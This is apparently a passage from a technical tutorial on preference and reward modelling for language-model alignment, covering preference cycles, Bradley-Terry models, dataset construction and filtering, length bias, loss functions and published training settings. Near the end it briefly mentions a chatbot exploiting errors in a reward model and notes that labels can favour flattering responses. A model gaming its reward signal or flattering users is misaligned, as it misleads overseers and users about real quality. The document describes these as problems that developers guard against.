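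Violation rates for longer answers vary by judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large preference dataset for long-form question answering, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Its test excludes triples in which one answer has already beaten both others, because they cannot form a cycle. This may make the rates higher than they would be under Xu and colleagues' count.

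When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 language models. A cycle would not have shown that responses lack a single score, because cycles can arise even when every response has a fixed score. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a version of a known dice puzzle. Each of three policies writes one of three responses, chosen with equal probability. The responses have qualities 2, 4 and 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third, and everyone prefers the higher-quality response. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

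Chawla and colleagues did more to separate real structure from noise. They asked seven language models to choose between items in four tasks, each with 50 items: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings, to estimate probabilities instead of relying on single answers.

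They then tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then the probability that A beats C should be at least the larger of those two probabilities. Bradley-Terry satisfies this condition, and so does any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise of the same kind to every score. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than sampling noise could explain, and they remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

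This is good evidence that one score per item is not enough for these models. However, the violations can include cases without a cycle, such as the earlier example with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60. The items were also not responses to prompts. Cities have a correct order by population, so violations on that task must come from inconsistent knowledge rather than competing values.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model behaves like a mixed group of annotators, each with a consistent ranking. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which picks one of several rankings at random for each comparison. The mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking, so it cannot explain every violation.

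They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the traffic dilemmas. The effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight, was about 2.6. This supports the idea that combining different people's preferences can produce group preferences that no single score describes. But moral dilemmas probably divide people more than summaries of Reddit posts do, and the effective number of rankings doesn't measure how often cycles occur among ordinary responses.

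Two papers that discuss cyclic preferences don't show that annotators produce cycles when they compare responses. Zhang and colleagues trained models on cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, but they constructed the cycles themselves by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For instance, one response might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. Their datasets can only be used to test whether a model can learn a cycle. Huang and colleagues write that human preferences are often cyclic, but they support this with earlier work on choice in general and with a paper by Munos and colleagues, whose cycles are constructed examples.

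Real cycles among responses are therefore plausible, especially where annotators want different things and the responses are close in quality. Nobody seems to have measured how common these cycles are in the human comparisons that developers use.

### Bradley-Terry as a ranking tool

If cycles are uncommon, a developer may not need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a requirement they call order consistency. Someone who generates eight responses and keeps the one with the highest score will keep the same one after any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling them all.

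The earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73 but A beats C with probability only 0.60, shows the appeal of this view. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair predicts 0.61, 0.61 and 0.72 for these probabilities. All three are wrong, but the model still ranks the responses correctly, so a developer choosing the best response would choose A.

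Xu and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry can be useful even with an intransitive judge. Such a judge is usually used to rank language models by comparing each one with a fixed baseline model, but they found that the ranking changed with the baseline. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Each of these scores summarises a whole model's comparisons with many opponents, which is an easier task than scoring a single response.

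Sun and colleagues emphasise this difference. The Chatbot Arena data they cite contain more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a reward model's training set, each response often appears in only one comparison. With so few comparisons per response, a reward model can work only because it computes scores from features that many texts share. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the predictions of a neural network trained this way approach the true preference probabilities as the data grow.

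They also argue that ranking responses doesn't require Bradley-Terry. A developer can instead train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether annotators chose it, and use the classifier's output as the score. This method still gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cycles either.

The argument from order consistency assumes that a true order exists, which a cycle rules out. Even without a cycle, Bradley-Terry can get the order wrong. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.99. A majority prefers A to either alternative. But if all three pairs are equally common, B has the higher average win rate, 0.72 against A's 0.55, so Bradley-Terry puts B first. A pairwise model with accurate probabilities would put A ahead of both.

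Knowing the order of the responses is also not enough when training has to compare mixes of them. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley-Terry is exactly right, with scores of 0 for y1, log 9 = 2.20 for y2 and log 2 = 0.69 for y3. Suppose the policy must produce y1 twice as often as y2, perhaps because training keeps it close to an earlier policy. Producing y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third gives an average score of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always producing y3. Yet annotators would prefer y3 to a response from that mix 50.5% of the time. Lowering the score of y2 from 2.20 to 2.00 leaves the order unchanged, but the average score of the mix falls to 0.67, so always producing y3 then has the higher average score.

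## The comparison data

A pairwise model learns only the preferences that its comparisons record. To make a dataset, developers choose prompts, generate two responses to each, ask annotators which is better, and discard judgments they don't trust. Most developers keep the details private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA made one of the better-documented datasets.

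### Choosing the prompts

The prompts decide which subjects the model practises on. Comparisons of news summaries teach it little about whether a piece of code runs.

Dong and colleagues compared two mixtures of public datasets. MIX1 combines dialogue, general instructions and summaries. MIX2 combines ten datasets and has far more data on code, mathematics and safety. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model trained on MIX1 scored 55.0% on safety and 62.4% on reasoning, compared with 87.8% and 86.4% for one trained on MIX2. The MIX2 model also had a newer base, Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 2 13B, so the change in data explains only part of the improvement.

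Annotators usually judge only the last reply in a conversation, but some projects collect a judgment at every turn and continue with the chosen reply, so one conversation yields several prompts. When the same person writes the prompts and judges the replies, they may favour replies that agree with them. A separate judge would avoid this bias, but Lambert notes that the conversation could then no longer continue in real time.

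### Sampling the two responses

The simplest way to get two responses to compare is to sample twice from the same language model. Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen, so the two responses differ more. According to Dong and colleagues, the Llama 2 project varied the temperature, while Anthropic drew responses from versions of its model saved at different points in training. UltraFeedback uses four responses to each prompt, each from a different model.

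Two samples from one model tend to share a style, so a preference model has to rely on the details to tell them apart. Responses from different models differ in many ways at once. If one of those models is much stronger, the preference model may simply learn to recognise the stronger model's tone or formatting.

Developers can also choose pairs whose responses differ widely in quality. To train their policy, Dong and colleagues ranked a batch of responses with a reward model and kept the best and the worst. If quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of eight responses differ by 2.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. These pairs give the policy a clear direction, but they would be poor training data for a preference model, which learns little about close calls from pairs with an obvious loser. It can get such pairs right from a crude feature,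 such as one response breaking off in the middle. Once the model gives the winner a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is only 0.01 in size, so the pair barely changes the model.

The model learns from close pairs for longer than from clear-cut ones, but their labels are noisier. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response, 40% of the labels favour the second, so the model needs many close pairs for the noise to average out.

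Lambert adds that the best comparisons are "on-policy", meaning here that the responses come from the current family of models. Each family has its own tendencies, and a preference model is most useful if it can judge the responses that the policy will write. In theory, using on-policy comparisons should matter less for a pairwise model.

### What annotators record

For HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotation company Scale AI gave each pair to between three and five annotators. They first scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of seven options and wrote a justification:

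| Score | Option |
|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1 | Response 1 is much better, better, or slightly better |
| 1, 2, 3 | Response 2 is slightly better, better, or much better |
| −100 | Neither response is valid |

The scale has no option for a tie because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to choose one response and look for small differences. Other projects, including Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), allow ties, but the model then needs a separate output for them.

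A graded score measures how strongly one annotator preferred a response, but it is easy to misread as a probability. A score of 1 means that the annotator saw a slight difference. If every annotator sees the same slight difference, they all choose the same response, and the preference probability is 100%. Converting strength into probability requires an extra assumption, so developers often record only which response was preferred or use the strength as a weight in the loss.

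Several labels for one pair give a direct estimate of the preference probability, although with three labels the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For the same money, a developer could label three times as many pairs once each. The training data would be more varied, but the developer would have no direct measure of how often people disagree.

Written justifications let the developer check why annotators chose as they did. The developer can also use them to train models that explain their own choices.

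Wang and colleagues asked annotators for both scores and comparisons, so they could check whether the comparisons add information. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated very strongly with the preference (0.90), perhaps partly because the same people gave both. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

Annotators receive a long document of instructions for labeling comparisons. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer revises the instructions along the way and expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The model therefore learns the preference probabilities of paid annotators working under a particular set of instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether such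 annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

### How filtering changes the probabilities

Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar scores for each pair and discarded the pair if those scores spanned more than two points, as −1, 2 and 3 do. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three scores, rounded to the nearest integer, and discarded the pair if the result was 0. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The two steps removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118, with 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

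In every pair that remains, the three scores that Wang and colleagues kept all favour the same response, because a pair with scores on both sides of the scale cannot pass both tests. The scale has no zero, so scores on opposite sides are at least two points apart, and only −1 and 1 are exactly two apart. Any mix of those two averages to a value that rounds to 0.

Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree gives clean labels but distorts the probabilities. Suppose two thirds of people slightly prefer the first response in a pair, and three people judge the pair independently. All three choose the first response with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and all three choose the second with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. The pair is kept only in these cases, so the first response is preferred in eight ninths of the remaining labels. A model that fits the filtered data perfectly would return 0.89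 instead of 0.67. In general, requiring three annotators to agree triples the log-odds.

Filtering doesn't change which response is more likely to win, so it does no harm if the model is only used to pick winners. It matters more if a developer uses the probability itself as a reward.

Dong and colleagues similarly removed pairs with a small score difference from datasets that came with scores, because such labels tend to be noisy. They also removed broken or meaningless samples, and the two steps together cut their data by about 10%.

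### Agreement and the limit on accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The raw scores had a κ of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar scores and removing pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878.

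The raw figure is a better guide than the last figure to how well a new annotator would match the others, because removing the scores that disagree is bound to raise agreement. Wang and colleagues, however, take the last figure as a sign of good reliability.

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate any model can be. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first response and p is above one half, the best possible model picks the first response and agrees with a random annotator with probability p. Two random annotators agree with each other less often, with probability p² + (1 − p)².

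Suppose two random annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If every pair is equally hard, each annotator picks the majority's choice about 82% of the time, so the best model matches about 82% of labels. If 40% of pairs are unanimous and the other 60% are coin flips, the best model matches only 70%. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a figure between these two. A model can therefore match single labels more often than people match each other without having memorised anything.

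The limit on accuracy also depends on the test labels. If every pair has p = 0.82, using the majority of three labels instead of one raises the limit from 82% to 91%. Munos and colleagues tested their models on high-confidence pairs, so their figures are weak evidence of how accurate the models are on close calls.

### Labels from people and labels from models

Munos and colleagues trained their pairwise model and their reward model on the same 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. The comparisons come from a dataset of Reddit posts that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. These summaries are also part of MIX1, together with HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue comparisons), SHP and UltraFeedback. MIX2 consists of the following datasets, with average response lengths in tokens:

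| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Preferred length | Rejected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 115,396 | 82 | 74 |
| SHP | People | 93,301 | 174 | 89 |
| HelpSteer | People | 37,131 | 116 | 89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | People | 26,874 | 70 | 75 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 | 211 |
| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | 397 | 417 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 428 | 401 |
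| Capybara | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 348 | 402 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 165 | 261 |
| Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 2,418 | 277 | 265 |

People labelled only about 32% of these 849,000 pairs, and 40% come from UltraFeedback alone. A model trained on MIX2 therefore mostly estimates which response an OpenAI model would prefer. Its output may be a good stand-in for human preference, but it is not the probability that a person would prefer the first response.

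Even some of the human labels are scores rather than comparisons. HelpSteer's annotators scored up to four responses to each prompt one at a time, and Dong and colleagues built pairs from the scores. They did the same with GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, where four responses give up to six pairs. The pairs for each prompt follow the order of the scores, so they can't form a cycle. A pairwise model trained on them therefore sees no examples of circular preferences, which it could in principle represent.

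Pairs built from scores may also be worse training data. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs were comparatively weak. They suspect that people apply different expectations when scoring one response than when comparing two.

Lambert names HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), as the largest recent releases of human preference data. The successor covers a wider range of tasks than the first, and several languages. Many new teams use labels from models instead, because human annotation is expensive.

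### Length bias in the labels

In six of the ten datasets, the preferred response is longer on average. The gap is 4% for Argilla-Math, while in SHP preferred responses are almost twice as long as rejected ones. Across all of MIX2, preferred responses average 259 tokens and rejected ones 224.

A longer response may be better because it contains more useful information, and averages can't show how often this happens. But whatever the reason for the labels, a model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by favouring length. A pairwise model can do this directly, by learning to pick the longer of the two responses.

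Dong and colleagues measured the effect in two reward models by generating several responses to each of 2,000 prompts and correlating score with length. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier public model, and 0.06 for their own model trained on MIX2. They suggest that UltraInteract, OpenOrca and Capybara helped, because the preferred responses in those datasets are shorter. The two reward models were built on different base models, so this is weak evidence that the data caused the difference. Still, mixing datasets with opposite length biases is a sensible precaution that doesn't require new labels.

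Length bias is one of the easier biases to detect. Lambert also warns of prefix bias, where the opening words of a response influence the choice too much, and of a preference for responses that flatter the reader.

### How many comparisons a model needs

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) give a theoretical answer in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Suppose a developer has a finite set F of candidate preference functions and picks the one that makes n observed labels most probable. For a true probability p and a predicted probability q, they measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance:

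(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

It is 0 when p and q are equal, at most 2, and never smaller than (p − q)². The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is at most

2 log(|F| / δ) / n,

where |F| is the number of candidates. Doubling the data halves the bound, but squaring the number of candidates only about doubles it.

For example, with a million candidates and 95% confidence, the bound for 7,118 comparisons is 0.0047, so the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability is at most 0.07. With 92,820 comparisons, this error is at most 0.02.

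The assumptions are strong:

- The true preference function is one of the candidates.
- No candidate ever predicts exactly 0 or 1.
- The comparisons are independent, and both responses come from the same policy.
- Each label is a random draw from the true preference probability, which rules out filtering for agreement.
- Training finds the best candidate exactly.
- The error is an average over the same kinds of prompts and responses as in the training data.

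Real networks also have far too many candidate settings for the bound to give a useful number. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so the bound stays above 2, the largest possible error, until the dataset reaches about 89 billion comparisons. Zhang, Zhou and Cai accept this and present the theorem as a guide to how error scales.

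The theorem covers any function of a prompt and two responses, including one whose preferences form cycles, although the paper's experiments use Bradley-Terry models. It doesn't establish whether a pairwise model needs more data than a reward model. If both use the same base network, they have nearly the same number of parameter settings, so the bound is nearly the same. But if no set of scores fits the preferences, the reward model doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that the true preference function is among the candidates.

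In practice, error can fall much more slowly with more data than the theorem suggests. In the synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, using 1,024 times as many comparisons cut the average error by only a little more than half, even when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry, while the root-mean-square bound would shrink by a factor of 32.

The quality of the labels can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B models trained on HH-RLHF did not exceed 60% on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, while one trained on HelpSteer2 exceeded 80%, even though HelpSteer2 has roughly a tenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF. They attribute the gap to noise in the HH-RLHF labels, though that dataset's responses also come from much older language models.

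Random errors in the labels increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference. If 90% of annotators prefer the first response and 45% of labels then flip at random, the first response wins only 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54% of the time. Most labels still favor it, but its lead over one half has shrunk from 40 points to 4, and detecting a lead that small takes on the order of a hundred times as many labels.

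Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this level of noise with artificial labels. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best and worst of the policy's responses for further training. With clean labels, the trained policy beat its starting version 84% of the time. With 45% of the labels flipped, it won only 17% of the time.

### Splitting the data

Developers set aside some comparisons to test the model, and they should split the data by prompt instead of by pair. UltraFeedback has more than five pairs for each prompt. If the training set contains A over B and B over C, a model can get the test pair A over C right by memorizing that A won and C lost. With a random 90/10 split of the pairs, nearly every test pair would share its prompt with a training pair, and the measured accuracy would be too high.

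When developers cut a conversation into several prompts, all of them should also go on the same side of the split, because the later prompts contain the earlier ones. Developers who combine datasets need to check for prompts that appear in more than one. UltraFeedback, for instance, takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which is a test set.

### Extra needs of a pairwise model

A pairwise model can train on the same comparisons as a reward model. Munos et al. and Dong et al. each trained both types on identical data. The order of the responses needs more care with a pairwise model because, unlike a reward model, it can learn from that order.

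In HelpSteer2-Preference, before pairs scored zero were removed, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour what they read last. In either case, a pairwise model could learn to favour the second response because of its position, so developers shuffle the order before training.

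Some uses of a pairwise model also require comparisons that ordinary datasets lack. HH-RLHF, for example, has almost exactly one pair per prompt, so it contains hardly any of the complete triples that a model needs to learn a cycle. To check the model's probabilities as well as its choice of winner, a developer needs several independent labels for some pairs, including pairs on which annotators disagree.

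## The loss function and the training run

Developers fit a pairwise model by maximum likelihood, just as they fit a reward model. Let q be the model's output for one comparison, its estimate of P(y1 ≻ y2 | x), where y1 is the response that comes first in the input. Let the label t be 1 if the annotator preferred y1 and 0 if the annotator preferred y2. The model gives the observed label a probability of q when t is 1 and 1 − q when t is 0, or in one expression

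q^t × (1 − q)^(1 − t).

If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. With tens of thousands of comparisons, the product is too small for a computer to represent, so developers take its logarithm, which turns it into a sum. Changing the sign and dividing by the number of comparisons gives the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison, it is

−[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)].

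*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to train a pairwise model that compares replies from Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

### Why the loss recovers the preference probability

Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer y1 in some pair. The average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its slope with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

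The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss has a single minimum at q = p. A model that can give every pair its own probability therefore minimises the loss by returning the true preference probability for each pair. Munos and colleagues specify that this applies only to prompts and responses that the data collection could have produced.

The minimum loss is above zero whenever annotators disagree. Zhang, Zhou and Cai split the average cross-entropy into the entropy of the labels, which depends only on p, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. In the earlier example with p = 2/3, the best possible loss was 0.637 and a guess of one half gave 0.693. A prediction of 0.9 gives 0.838, so a confident prediction in the right direction can do worse than a guess of one half.

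Other losses can have their minimum at a different value of q. The average absolute error between t and q, for example, is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 2/3 this equals 2/3 − q/3, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained on this loss would learn to pick the more likely winner with full confidence, so its output would no longer be a preference probability.

### The constant answer

Many datasets store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. Munos and colleagues write the loss in the same order, as −log P(y_w ≻ y_l | x), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same form. For an antisymmetric model, this is the same loss as before, because P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) equals q or 1 − q, depending on the label.

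A network that reads both responses together has no built-in antisymmetry. If the code puts the preferred response first in every example, every label is 1, and the network can drive the loss towards zero by adding a large constant to its log-odds, so that it predicts 1 whatever the responses contain. Tang and colleagues state that the minimiser of this loss is the true preference probability, which is correct only for antisymmetric models. They warn that the loss may cause position bias, but an unconstrained model minimises it by always preferring the first response.

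A reward model doesn't have this problem, because a constant added to all its scores cancels out.

If the preferred response comes first in a fraction k of the examples, regardless of which response it is, the log-odds that minimize the loss shift by log(k / (1 − k)) for every pair. With k = 0.6 the shift is 0.41, so when annotators split evenly on a pair, whichever response comes first gets a probability of 0.60. As k approaches 1, the shift grows without limit.

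The simplest remedy is to put the responses in random order and set the label to match, as both Dong and colleagues and Nie and colleagues do. If the code shuffles the responses but still marks the first as the winner, a model that always picks the first again has zero loss.

Tang and colleagues instead write a loss that covers both orders:

−½ log P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) − ½ log(1 − P(y_l ≻ y_w | x)).

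If the model always outputs 1, the second term is now infinite. If it always outputs some other constant c, the loss is −½ log c − ½ log(1 − c), which has a minimum of log 2 at c = 0.5.

To find the true minimiser, take two responses a and b, and let a fraction p of annotators prefer a. Averaged over the labels, the terms that contain P(a ≻ b | x) add up to

−½ [p log P(a ≻ b | x) + (1 − p) log(1 − P(a ≻ b | x))].

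This is half the average loss from before, so its minimum is at P(a ≻ b | x) = p. By the same argument, the best value for P(b ≻ a | x) is 1 − p. The ideal model is therefore antisymmetric, even though the architecture doesn't force it to be. Randomly ordering the two responses gives the same loss on average but needs one pass per comparison instead of two. In practice, some position bias remains with either method.

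The usual validation check may miss this bug, because the same code often prepares the training and validation data. Accuracy is then close to 100% on both. Swapping the two responses in each validation pair, along with their labels, reveals the bug, because accuracy drops to nearly zero.

### One training step

Suppose a label-token model reads the two goldfish poems and produces a logit of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The log-odds s are 1.0, so the numbers match the earlier reward-model example: the first poem gets a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds is

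q − t,

which is −0.27 for label A and 0.73 for label B. Training moves against the gradient, so label A raises the log-odds and label B lowers them. If the update moved the log-odds by half the gradient, they would go from 1.0 to 1.13 or to 0.63, and the probability from 0.73 to 0.76 or to 0.65.

The update changes the network's weights, and the log-odds change as a result. Backpropagation computes, layer by layer, how much each weight affects the log-odds and multiplies that by q − t. In a reward model, the gradient flows back through two passes, raising the chosen response's score in one and lowering the rejected response's score in the other. In a pairwise model, it flows back through a single pass over both responses, so one step can strengthen the attention between matching details, such as the "two" and "twenty" minutes in the goldfish-feeding answers.

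The gradient also shows how a model can learn a probability from yes-or-no labels. Suppose the true preference probability is 2/3 and the model already returns 2/3. Each label for the first response pushes the log-odds up by 1/3, and each label for the second pushes them down by 2/3. Labels for the first response are twice as common, so the pushes cancel out on average.

Dong and colleagues treat the task as ordinary next-token prediction, in which the loss for label A is −log pA and pA is a share of the whole vocabulary. This loss has two parts:

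−log pA = −log(pA / (pA + pB)) − log(pA + pB).

The first part is the cross-entropy for the choice between A and B. The second part pushes probability from other tokens onto these two letters. With pA = 0.60 and pB = 0.30, the total loss is 0.51, of which 0.11 comes from the second part. The second part soon disappears because the model learns that the answer is always A or B.

Developers who use this method should compute the loss only on the label token. Otherwise, two responses of 1,000 tokens each would add 2,000 terms to the loss, while the preference would add only one. The method is meant for models that output the label immediately after the input. For models that write out their reasoning first, developers often use reinforcement learning instead.

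### Soft labels, ties and strength of preference

The loss also works when t is a fraction. If three of four annotators prefer the first response, the developer can set t = 0.75, and the loss equals the average over the four separate labels. If the model returns 0.73 for this pair, the gradient is −0.02. With the majority label t = 1, the gradient would be −0.27, and training would keep pushing the output towards 1 even though the annotators disagreed.

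*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, comes with scoring models trained this way. The target is the share of designers who chose each image. The loss also gives more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed, which reduces the influence of noisy pairs but has a drawback.

Suppose that two thirds of people prefer the first response and three people judge each pair. If unanimous pairs have a weight of 1 and split pairs a weight of 1/3, the weighted average of the targets is 0.76 instead of 0.67. Discarding every pair without full agreement distorts the average in the same way, but more severely.

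Soft labels can also come from another model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai fit a reward model to human comparisons, then mixed its predictions with the original labels. If the reward model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.73, and the label and prediction have equal weight, the target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.865. They used these targets to train a policy directly, with a cross-entropy loss of the same form.

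In their controlled test, the policy's average win rate was 68.0% with these targets and 63.3% with the original labels. A third method, which softened every label by the same amount (0.3), reached 54.7%, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which pairs are close, not from softer labels in general. Uniform softening also biases the predicted probabilities. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.82 when the true probability is 0.9.

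A tie can enter the loss as t = 0.5, which treats it as a coin flip, as in the earlier three-letter example. A model with a separate output for ties uses the three-way version of the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the observed option.

Graded strength is harder to use, because strength and probability are different quantities. One option is to multiply the loss by the strength. Suppose two thirds of annotators slightly prefer the first response (weight 1) and one third strongly prefer the second (weight 3). The best prediction for the first response is then

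(2/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3) = 0.4.

The model now picks the second response, although most people prefer the first. A developer may want this, but the output is no longer a preference probability.

Another option is to subtract a margin m from the preferred response's log-odds before computing the loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences. This trains the model to predict a larger difference between the responses than the labels alone justify. With p = 2/3 and a margin of 1 for every label, the prediction that minimizes the loss rises from 2/3 to 0.77.

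### From raw comparisons to a checkpoint

A typical training run has these steps:

1. Clean the comparisons and decide what t should be for each pair, including ties and pairs with several labels.
2. Split the data by prompt into training, validation and test sets.
3. Put the two responses of each training pair in random order and set t to match. Keep both orders of each validation pair.
4. Insert the prompt and responses into the template, shortening each part separately if the text is too long.
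5. Load a pretrained language model and choose the read-out, either two label tokens or a new head.
6. Run a batch of comparisons through the model, compute each q, and average the losses.
7. Backpropagate the loss and update the weights. Repeat steps 6 and 7 for the rest of the data.
8. At regular intervals, save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and measure its loss and accuracy on the validation set.
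9. Stop when the validation results level off or the planned number of passes is complete, and keep the best checkpoint.
10. Check the calibration of its probabilities and correct it if necessary. Then measure the result once on the test set.

Validation accuracy is a sensible criterion for choosing a checkpoint if the model only has to pick the better response. If its probabilities will serve as rewards, validation loss is better, because accuracy is the same whether the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

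### Published training runs

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start (warm-up) and often lower it later, for example along a cosine curve. The batch size is the number of examples in each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The table gives the settings for three projects that trained pairwise models and for Dong and colleagues' reward model. A dash marks a setting missing from the project's description of the run.

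| Setting | Munos and colleagues, pairwise | Tang and colleagues, pairwise | Dong and colleagues, pairwise | Dong and colleagues, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | T5X, 110 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | T5X, 770 million and 11 billion parameters | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Learning rate | – | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.000002 |
| Warm-up | – | 1,000 steps | First 3% of steps | First 3% of steps |
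| Later schedule | – | – | Cosine | Cosine |
| Batch size | – | 32 (770 million), 16 (11 billion) | 128 | 512 |
| Input | – | Up to 1,024 tokens | Packed blocks of 3,072 tokens | – |
| End of training | – | When validation accuracy levels off | One epoch | One epoch |

Munos and colleagues trained preference models of three sizes. Larger models were more accurate on the test set, but going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters improved accuracy only a little, so they used the 3-billion-parameter model for the rest of their work.

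Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human labels, then used it in place of human annotators to relabel the training data. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on the new labels, and this model supplied the preferences for policy training. They stopped training when validation accuracy levelled off but applied no strict rule, so another team could not reproduce the stopping point exactly.

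Their learning rate is 20 times that of Dong and colleagues' pairwise model, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Researchers usually train T5 models with Adafactor, an optimiser that scales its updates differently from the Adam-type optimisers common for Llama models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 at a rate of 0.0001 might well damage it.

Dong and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for the pairwise model and 512 for the reward model, but the two batches probably hold similar numbers of comparisons. For the pairwise model, they packed several comparisons into each block of 3,072 tokens. The two responses in a MIX2 pair total about 483 tokens, so with 100 tokens for the prompt, about five pairs fit in a block. If the batch size counts blocks, a batch holds around 670 comparisons. When comparisons are packed this way, a label token should not be able to attend to other comparisons in its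 block.

Even so, the pairwise model's learning rate was two and a half times higher. Any difference in accuracy between the two models may therefore come partly from the training settings and not only from reading both responses together.

In a more recent recipe, Nie and colleagues started both a pairwise model and a reward model from Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on the same preference data. They use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning but calculate win rates with both models when they evaluate a new chatbot. A chatbot that exploits an error in the reward model is then less likely to have a high win rate under both.

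Zhang, Zhou and Cai report full settings for their 2026 experiments, but only for reward models. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 256. Together with Dong and colleagues' settings, these suggest that a reasonable starting point for a pairwise model of that size is one epoch, a few hundred comparisons per batch and a learning rate of a few millionths.

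### Overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training comparisons while getting worse on new ones. Training for a single epoch limits overfitting because it uses each comparison only once. The loss on each new batch then works almost like a validation loss, except where several pairs share a prompt or a response.

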